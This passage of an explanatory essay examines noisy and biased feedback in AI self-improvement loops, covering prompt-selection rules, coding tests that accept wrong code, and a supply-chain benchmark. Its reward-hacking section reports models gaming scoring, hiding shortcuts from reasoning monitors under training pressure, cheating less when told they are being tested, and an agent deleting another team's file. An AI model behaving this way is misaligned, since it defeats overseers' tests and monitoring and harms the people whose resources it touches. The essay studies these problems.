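McNemar's test counts only the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. It accepts the rewrite if a result at least as lopsided would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Five wins and no losses pass, with a chance of 1 in 32, but four wins and no losses fail, with a chance of 1 in 16. If two versions differ on one question in ten, a set of 16 rarely contains five such questions. In eight runs of the larger model on TREC, the test accepted one rewrite, while the simple rule accepted 19, of which only three were harmful. The real gain was 1.8 points with the test and 14.0 with the simple rule.

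Another rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Each half had only eight of the 16 questions, which raised the error in each comparison to about 11 points. On average, this rule finished 1.6 points behind the simple one, with a standard error of 1.2.

The most sophisticated rule used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, then reduced each measured gain based on those estimates. It did better than the simple rule when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the simple rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8 per cent of decisions instead of 44. Over whole runs, however, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule, with a standard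 error of 1.1.

The likely reason is that reusing the questions already makes the simple rule strict. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60 per cent but got 12 of the 16 selection questions right (75 per cent). A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65 per cent must then get at least 13 right to replace it. If its answers are unrelated to the current version's, it has about a 13 per cent chance of doing so. If the current version had scored 10, close to its true level, the chance would be 49 per cent. The lucky version therefore stays in place and blocks a better one, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. It also blocks many harmful rewrites, so an additional strict test adds less. The effect is weaker if a rewrite is similar enough to the current version to share its luck.

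The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gain from changes accepted against an already selected version was 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumes fresh questions. In exploratory runs with 256 questions, the share of rewrites that looked better fell from 61 per cent in the first round to 1.7 per cent in rounds 11 to 20. But the share that were truly better by more than 1.8 points also fell, from 32 to 2.3 per cent, so there may have been few good rewrites left to block.

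Drawing new selection questions every round should prevent lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting Hu and Tang tested. The loop accepted twice as many rewrites, a larger share of them were harmful, and the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. These figures come from only three runs of each kind.

Strict rules look much better in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which treats each decision about whether to accept a new version as a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1. For each question that only one version gets right, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if that was the new version and by 0.5 if it was the old one. It accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of accepting it is at most 1 in 20. In runs where small Qwen models gave randomly varying answers and no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to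 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent failed to help on a separate set of 120 questions. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run.

The two studies differ mainly in the size of the available gains. In most of the runs where a real gain was possible, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 40 points, which almost any test would detect. With a smaller planted gain of about 18 points, the simple rule captured all of it and the betting test captured about 14 points. A test that requires eight wins without a loss is too strict when gains come in small steps and the set has 16 questions. The smallest model in the PACE experiments also lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the simple rule. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their main study.

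### Measuring the final result separately

Since changing the acceptance rule did so little, it may be better to leave the loop alone and measure its result independently. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 the loop had used to score rewrites on 16 questions. The new scores removed the average bias in the estimated gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so an error of that size still left the gain in any single run uncertain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

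Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a fuller check for loops that end with a shortlist of versions. They split a separate pool of questions in two, use one part to decide how much weight each version gets, and score those weights on the other part. They repeat this with many splits and average the scores. The average estimates how well the selection procedure performs on new questions, which is usually more useful than knowing which version happened to win.

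Held-out questions lose this advantage if a loop keeps reusing them. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that adopted a change only if it passed a held-out check. In one run, the loop kept adopting small changes that passed, but several of them reworked questions that earlier changes had already fixed, and overall accuracy stayed near 79 per cent. The paper proposes that a loop stop adopting changes once the gains no longer exceed the noise.

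### AutoScientists and the second run

Noise can also come from the system being tested. In the autoresearch loop that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits a program that trains a small language model. According to *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), the standard version runs the program for 300 seconds after each edit and keeps the edit if the model's prediction error on validation text is the lowest so far. The same program gives different results with different random seeds.

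This noise matters less when improvements are large. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured it in 26 five-minute runs on a desktop computer. Two of the three changes tested produced gains of about three and nine times the standard deviation between seeds, large enough for a single run to detect. A single run is riskier for smaller changes. The paper cites an estimate, from a similar benchmark, that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement.

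Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, built a team of agents with a rule for handling such noise. Nine agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, propose and run experiments and share a champion, the best program so far. Each new experiment modifies the champion, so a change that wins by luck affects every later comparison, a problem they call champion pollution. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of identical code, the rule is:

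- If the new program beats the champion by more than 2σ, it becomes the champion.
- If it wins by 2σ or less, the agent runs it again with another seed, and it becomes the champion only if it wins both times.
- If it does not win, the agents reject it.

The system estimates σ from the differences between the first and second runs of programs that fell in the middle band, so it needs no separate experiments. It makes the estimate after three such pairs and fixes it after five, so that the standard does not keep changing.

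The rule's effect can be calculated if the errors follow a bell curve and the champion's recorded score equals its true average.

| True gain | Accepted after one run | Accepted under the AutoScientists rule | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1σ | 16% | 3% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 1.5 |
| +1σ | 84% | 73% | 1.7 |
| +2σ | 98% | 97% | 1.5 |

The second run eliminates most harmful changes and halves the number of useless ones, and it adds about half a run per attempt. A quarter of useless changes still pass, because each has an even chance of winning each run. Lock-in also remains a problem: if the champion's score was lucky by 1σ, a real gain of 1σ passes only 26 per cent of the time.

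The evidence that the rule helped in practice is thin. In one run of 75 experiments, the agents accepted seven improvements, and the second run blocked only one candidate. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not test the system without this rule.

The team did better than a single agent running autoresearch when both started from the same improved program. It accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, while the single agent accepted none in 100. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting program's score to allow for noise. The team also had more agents and a discussion forum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second run. When both systems started from the original program, the team's lead after 50 experiments was 0.0013 bits per byte (the unit of prediction error), less than 2σ.

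### The price of averaging

Repetition cures random error at a predictable price. The method that gave 400 episodes for the 100-decision example applies to any comparison of two programs. Detecting a true gain *d* at two standard errors takes

n = 8σ²/d²

runs of each program. A gain as large as σ takes eight runs of each, and a gain half that size takes 32.

In the AutoScientists run, σ was about 0.001 and three of the accepted changes improved the score by only about 0.0005. Confirming one of these to two standard errors would take 64 five-minute runs, or more than five hours of computing. All 75 experiments together took about 6.4 hours. Running experiments in parallel on four graphics processors cut the average time per experiment only from 9.7 to 4.4 minutes, because the agents still needed time to reason between runs.

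Repeating evaluations also leaves fewer for testing new ideas. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA made about ten times as many attempts to improve its instructions when it compared them on 16 questions as when it used 256. Hu and Tang found that its real gain on TREC was about 19 points either way, because the extra attempts made up for the noisier comparisons. They also tested MIPROv2, which draws up a list of instructions in advance and then searches for the best one. With the number of trials fixed, using 256 questions instead of 16 raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but took 16 times as many evaluations.

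When trials are quick and the scoring has no consistent bias, a self-improvement loop can choose quickly using noisy scores, then do a little extra testing to check the final choice carefully. Adding more test questions would not remove a consistent bias. When each trial is slow, even the final check may take too long. For example, a real wholesaler comparing two buying policies would need to run each for 32 quarters, or 16 years in all, to detect a gain in quarterly profit half as large as the usual random variation.

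## Code that passes its tests for the wrong reasons

Software tests can have a consistent bias of the kind that adding more test questions does not remove. A test is a short program that runs other code and checks the result. A coding agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, usually until every test passes. Each round takes seconds or minutes, and the same code normally gets the same result, so the feedback is prompt and almost free of noise.

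Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the number of days in February, and the tests check that it gives 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both tests, although it is wrong for 2100. A function that contains only those two answers also passes. Wrong code that passes its tests is a false pass. Correct code can also fail, for example if the tests call the function by a name that the request never mentioned and the agent chose a different one.

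### Retrying until something passes

Let *p* be the share of an agent's attempts that are right and *a* the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept. If the tests accept every right attempt and the attempts are independent, then

chance that the first pass is right = p / (p + a(1 − p))

Suppose the tests accept every right attempt and 10 per cent of wrong ones. On a task where one attempt in five is right, 100 attempts include 20 right ones, which all pass, and 80 wrong ones, of which 8 pass. The first attempt to pass is therefore right 20 times out of 28, or 71 per cent of the time. On a harder task, where one attempt in fifty is right, 2 right attempts and about 10 wrong ones pass out of every 100, so the first attempt to pass is right only 17 per cent of the time.

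| Share of attempts that are right | Average attempts until a pass (tests accept 10% of wrong code) | First pass is right (tests accept 10% of wrong code) | First pass is right (tests accept 1% of wrong code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 34% | 84% |
| 2% | 8.5 | 17% | 67% |

Retrying is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, and the agent gets little warning of this. If one attempt in fifty is right, an agent with perfect tests would need 50 attempts on average. With tests that pass one wrong attempt in ten, it stops after eight or nine on average. Even on a task it can't solve, it gets a pass after ten attempts on average.

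In practice, each attempt depends on earlier ones, because the agent reads the failures and revises its code. Revising can improve later attempts, but it can also produce code that works only on the tested cases. For example, if someone adds a test for 2100 to a leap-year function, the agent can add a special case for 2100, and the function will still be wrong for 2200.

A second set of tests helps if it catches different faults. If it also accepts 10 per cent of wrong code, independently of the first set, only 1 per cent of wrong code passes both, as in the last column. But people who write tests tend to overlook the same unusual cases. If the second set catches only half of the faults that the first one missed, the first program to pass both sets on the hardest task in the table is correct 29 per cent of the time instead of 67. Hidden judges like those in *EdgeBench* have the same limit.

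It is realistic for tests to accept 10 per cent of wrong solutions. In May 2026 the company Datacurve checked SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks. According to VentureBeat, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. The benchmark's tests had accepted 8.5 per cent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, the first solution to pass the tests would be correct 69 per cent of the time if one attempt in five is correct, and 15 per cent of the time if one in fifty is. The error rates are rough estimates because the judging model can make mistakes, and Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote.

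### Passing code under review by maintainers

METR asked four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written code changes that had passed tests. The maintainers came from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. The AI changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

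Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own project's past decisions. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted has an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

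The adjustment is fair if maintainers reject good AI-written changes at the same rate as good human-written ones. That is plausible but uncertain, because they may have remembered some of the human changes or recognised the style of the AI ones.

The maintainers could reject a change because it did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, such as by ignoring the project's conventions. A change that passes the tests without fixing the issue is a false pass in the strict sense, but a working change that is badly written is not, since the tests were not meant to measure style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors of this sort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more issues than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed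 without fixing the issue, so part of the apparent progress was false.

These results imply that tests accept unsuitable code much more often than 10 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 60 issues out of 100, and half of those 60 changes are good enough to merge into the project. Then 70 of the 100 changes are not good enough, and the tests have accepted 30 of them, or 43 per cent. If an agent retries until it passes such tests, and one attempt in five is good enough to merge, the first attempt to pass will be good enough only 37 per cent of the time.

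METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an agent's success rate falls to one half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, but METR is confident that using tests overstates the length by a large factor.

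METR's main caveat is that each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work in response to a maintainer's comments, as human developers usually do. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The study also includes no models released after 2025. Review comments would probably be better feedback than tests because they directly address the real goal, but they take up a maintainer's time and arrive much later.

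### Tests that reject right code

SWE-bench Verified grades each task with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. Most of these tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue, and developers wrote them to check their own solution, not every possible one.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

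The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details of the original solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the request, so a working solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the request did not mention. One request describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original change fixed three faults and the tests cover all three.

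About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9. A developer who compared two leading models by their scores was therefore partly measuring which one had guessed what the tests checked for.

A model can also pass tests because it has already seen the answer, and a passing result doesn't show whether it used memory or skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

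METR found that tests rejected valid changes much less often than OpenAI did. Among 27 issues for which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, the tests had rejected a valid change in only one. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests are most likely, and because 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate.

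OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgement put the figure at 4.1 per cent. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

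Tests that reject correct code also make an agent that retries more likely to end up with wrong code. If an agent is right one time in five, and the tests accept every right attempt and 10 per cent of wrong ones, then 20 right and 8 wrong attempts pass out of every 100, and the agent's first pass is right 71 per cent of the time. If the tests instead reject half of the right attempts, only 10 of those pass, and the figure falls to 56 per cent. If the tests reject every natural solution, the agent keeps trying until it finds something that passes for another reason.

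### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent working on SWE-bench never sees the tests that grade it. It can run the project's existing tests, and it often writes its own, though it is not obvious that writing them helps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by agents using six models. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files on 97.6 per cent of issues and solved 63.4 per cent, while GPT-5.2 wrote them on only 2.4 per cent and solved 71.8 per cent.

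Differences between models could hide a benefit from writing tests, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
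| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved is statistically significant, but both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. Across the two, 91 issues went from unsolved to solved and 113 went the other way, a gap that chance alone would produce more than one time in ten. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so testing could still have a real benefit, though it would be modest and take a great deal of computation. Each model ran only once per issue under each instruction. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each, but 27 of them were different, which suggests how much results vary between runs.

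The contents of the test files may explain part of this. They had more statements that printed a value for the agent to read than statements that checked a value against an expected one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and 5 automatic checks. Agents therefore mainly used test files to see what the code did. This is useful, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so the agent has to know the right value to notice the error.

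The automatic checks have the same weakness, because more than half of them required one exact answer, which the agent had to supply. Suppose a shop's owner asks for free delivery on orders over $50, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $50. It writes code that makes delivery free at $50 and a test that checks for this. The test passes, but that is no evidence that the code or the test is right, because both come from the same misreading.

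In Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes a program and some tests for it, runs them, writes itself a note on what went wrong and tries again. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 1.4 per cent of the time on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 16.3 per cent of the time on MBPP, a similar set. Reflexion raised the success rate on HumanEval from 80 to 91 per cent, but on MBPP the same model scored 77 per cent with it and 80 per cent without it.

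Agents can be thorough in choosing test inputs. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared about 180,000 test files from agents with about 25,000 from people. The agents' files covered nearly twice the variety of unusual inputs, such as empty lists and zeros. They also contained more of the patterns that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as reading files or using random numbers, which would add noise to the feedback. The comparison relied mainly on the text of the tests, so it can't establish how many faults the tests would catch.

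A similar problem arose in the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley that Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described in 2023. Its robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the product from its X-ray pattern. If too little of the intended compound has formed, the software tries another recipe. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that about two-thirds were probably known materials in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed a regular arrangement. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so the software could mistake a known material for a new one and stop looking for a better recipe. The A-Lab team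 stood by its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the data more carefully.

### Training on a check that accepts wrong answers

When a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning and uses the tests as the score, a false pass ends one search and also reinforces the wrong code, because every passing episode gets the same credit whether or not its code is right. On the hardest task in the first table, 83 per cent of passes are wrong, so most of the credit goes to wrong code.

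The share of wrong code that passes the tests also changes during training, because it depends on the code the agent submits as well as on the tests. Suppose 20 per cent of an agent's attempts are right at first and 10 per cent of its wrong attempts pass, for an overall pass rate of 28 per cent. Training then teaches the agent to write wrong code that is more likely to pass, until half of its wrong attempts do. The pass rate rises to 60 per cent, although still only 20 per cent of the attempts are right. A developer who sees only the pass rate would think the training had worked very well.

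Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Developers can often catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, since models often mention the shortcuts they are about to take. A developer might then be tempted to penalise the model for mentioning them.

Google studied what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, using a small existing run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start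 of training to 36.4 per cent at the end.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were about 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, such remarks stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

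Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Rates of reward hacking now differ greatly between models. The AI safety company Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

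These tests are a proxy for how a model behaves at work, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. On a separate coding task whose scoring had real, unplanned flaws, Fable 5.2 did exploit them. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if they hold up, training that lowers a model's cheating rate on recognisable tests could improve its behaviour on ordinary tasks much less.

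## Managing supplies when the true state is hidden

A coding agent can still read the code when its tests mislead it, but an importer whose goods arrive late often cannot look up the cause. It might be a congested port, a failing supplier or a closed canal, and each calls for a different response. Sagar Deb and Ashwanth Krishnan of the company QpiAI built *STOCKTAKE* to test agents in the importer's position.

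The agent manages orders for an importer that ships one electronic product from Asia to Europe. It starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. Each week for 26 weeks it chooses a quantity, a supplier and a route, and it must write down its reasons before the simulation moves on. Shipping a unit takes three weeks and costs about $4 through the Suez Canal, or four weeks and $6 around the Cape of Good Hope. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, but carries at most 20 units. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every missed sale costs $20. The score is the total cost, and an agent that recognises trouble early can deal with it more cheaply.

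Six hidden conditions affect that cost: customer demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, congestion at the destination port, the quality of the goods and the state of the canal. Each changes randomly from week to week, regardless of what the agent does. The random seed therefore fixes every disruption and reading in advance, so they are the same for any two agents run on the same seed.

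The agent sees only symptoms, which are unreliable in different ways. Waiting times at the port are noisy, because they differ by only a few days between a clear port and one where trouble is building, and random variation is about as large. The supplier scorecard is misleading, because it always shows one grade better than the truth. The agent can check it against deliveries, since a healthy supplier ships the whole order, a wobbling one about half and a degraded one nothing. The count of ships passing through the canal is exact, but a sudden fall has two possible causes.

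### Belief about a congested port

The standard mathematical model of such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six parts.

| Part | Symbol | Example from *STOCKTAKE* |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The six hidden conditions, the stock and the ships at sea |
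| Actions | A | Order 20 units through the canal |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′) | A congested port stays congested next week with probability 0.85, for up to eight weeks |
| Reward | R(s, a) | The week's costs, counted as a negative number |
| Observations | Ω | The weekly report |
| Observation probabilities | O(s′, a, o) | The wait for a berth averages about 1 day at a clear port and 16 at a congested one |

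"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant, such as how long the port has already been congested.

The agent never sees the state, so it has to choose its actions from its belief. Suppose the port is congested with probability 0.2, and a slow reading (a long wait for a berth) has probability 0.7 if the port is congested and 0.2 if it is clear. In 100 such weeks, the port is congested in 20, of which 14 give a slow reading. It is clear in the other 80, of which 16 also give a slow reading. Of the 30 weeks with a slow reading, 14 have a congested port, so one slow reading raises the probability from 0.2 to 14/30, or 0.47. A second slow reading raises it to 0.75:

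0.467 × 0.7 / (0.467 × 0.7 + 0.533 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the second reading is normal instead, the probability falls to 0.25.

The port can also change between readings, so the agent has to predict before it corrects. Suppose a congested port stays congested with probability 0.85 and a clear one becomes congested with probability 0.05. After the first slow reading, the predicted probability for the next week is 0.467 × 0.85 + 0.533 × 0.05 = 0.42, and a second slow reading then raises it only to 0.72. In general, the new belief in a state s′ is

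b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of a state, O weights it by how well that state explains the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. T and O together are a world model, and without them an agent cannot turn its readings into probabilities.

An agent can keep its current belief instead of the whole history. In the simpler calculation, where the port does not change, one slow reading and one normal reading give a belief of 0.25 in either order, so the agent does not need to remember which came first. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has the correct belief, more information about the past would not help it.

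An agent should also avoid keeping only the most likely state. After one slow reading, the port is still more likely to be clear than congested, but an agent that recorded only "clear" would order as usual. Holding a spare unit for a week costs $1 and missing a sale costs $20, so it is worth holding the unit whenever the chance of needing it is above about 5 per cent. With a 47 per cent chance of congestion, the agent should clearly prepare for it.

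### The canal and one ambiguous signal

Rising tension around the canal can lead to a closure, with probability 0.50, or a false alarm, with probability 0.20. Both begin with the same fall in the number of ships, so in the first week of a fall the probability of a closure is about 71 per cent, and nothing in the weekly report can refine that estimate. A week later, the ships return if the alarm was false and stay away if the canal is closed.

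Suppose the agent has to order 20 units in the first week. Sending them around the Cape costs an extra $2 a unit, plus $1 a unit for the additional week at sea, or $60 in total. Suppose also that using the canal would cost $300 in delays and missed sales if the closure is real. The expected loss from using the canal is 0.71 × $300, or about $214, so the Cape is the better choice. But two times in seven the ships return and the $60 looks wasted. If the agent learned from this result, it would use the canal at the next alarm, risking an average loss of $214 to save $60.

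The agent in this example gets a prompt and accurate result but still can't learn from it what to change, because the right decision loses money whenever the alarm is false. It could estimate the odds of a false alarm after many alarms, but tension begins in only about one calm week in twelve, so a 26-week run has perhaps two. The agent has to know the odds already or work them out from what it knows about canals.

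It can also pay $30 for a briefing on the canal's true state. With 20 units to ship, the briefing saves the $60 only if the alarm is false, so the average saving is $17, less than the briefing's price. With 60 units, the average saving is $51, and the briefing is worth buying. In a POMDP, buying information is an action like any other, and its value depends on whether the information would change the next decision.

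### A reference policy with the same information

A high final cost does not show whether an agent misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into the same two parts, a state estimator that updates its belief about the hidden state and a policy that turns that belief into actions. To measure the two parts separately, *STOCKTAKE* compares each agent with two reference policies.

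The lower one ignores the symptoms. It sets a target of 93 units, which is average demand over four weeks plus a safety margin, and each week orders enough to bring its stock and goods in transit up to that level.

The upper one gets the same weekly report as the agent and never sees the hidden state. It updates the exact probability of each of the six conditions and uses those probabilities to sample about 200 possible futures. It then tests a short list of actions in each future and takes the one with the lowest average cost.

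In *STOCKTAKE*, this policy and the agent get the same observations, so missing information cannot explain the gap between their results. In RetailBench, a similar simulation of a supermarket, the reference policy reads data that the agent never gets, so an agent could fall short of it because of missing information or poor decisions. The reference policy in *STOCKTAKE* does have one advantage in that it knows the true probabilities in T and O, while the agent gets only a description of them in words.

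The skill score places each agent between the two:

skill = (cost of the symptom-blind rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the symptom-blind rule − cost of the fair reference)

A score of 0 matches the rule that ignores symptoms, and a score of 1 matches the fair reference. On one seed, the rule that ignores symptoms cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, giving Sonnet 5 a skill score of 562/2,169, or 0.26. Scores above 1 are possible because the reference considers only a short list of actions and can do badly by chance on a particular seed.

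### Four models that saw the problems

In July 2026, the developers ran each of four models once on 50 seeds. They had dropped seeds on which the two reference policies cost almost the same, and had given extra weight to seeds with three or more problems at once. A small language model read the agent's written reasons for each week and marked which conditions the agent had named as current problems.

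| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay in detection (weeks) | Skill score | Seeds on which it beat the blind rule | Diagnosed problem weeks with missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

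The models detected problems about equally well, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems fastest, yet did worse on average than a rule that ignores symptoms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat that rule on more than half the seeds, but some very expensive runs pulled its average score below zero.

The agents erred in both directions. On one seed, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order, planning to reconsider when conditions eased. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, because it thought the 104 units in transit were enough, although many were stuck in the congestion it had diagnosed. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 per week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

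DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. Within two weeks of correctly diagnosing the closure, the agent had locked in freight rates for a month, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, for a total of almost ten weeks' supply. It was still paying for this protection after the canal reopened, and finished with a skill score of −1.45.

The same model can both overuse and underuse the remedies. Claude Sonnet 5 had higher costs than the blind rule on nine seeds, and each time its air freight bill alone was larger than the difference. GPT-5.4 used too little protection. In 87 per cent of the seeds with a spike in freight rates, it never locked in a rate, although it mentioned the spikes when explaining its decisions. It still had the best score, so underusing the remedies seems to have cost less than overusing them.

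The last column of the table is weaker evidence that the models failed to act on their diagnoses than it looks. All four models missed sales more often in problem weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had not (34 against 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are easier to notice. In addition, sea freight takes at least three weeks, so the stock on the shelf depends on orders placed before the diagnosis.

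The published detection measures also do not count false alarms, so an agent that complained about the port every week would catch every episode of congestion immediately. About nine in ten of Claude Sonnet 5's air orders on its nine worst seeds coincided with a real disruption, so few of them were false alarms. The developers did not check this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5, and some of those models' overspending may have been a response to problems that did not exist.

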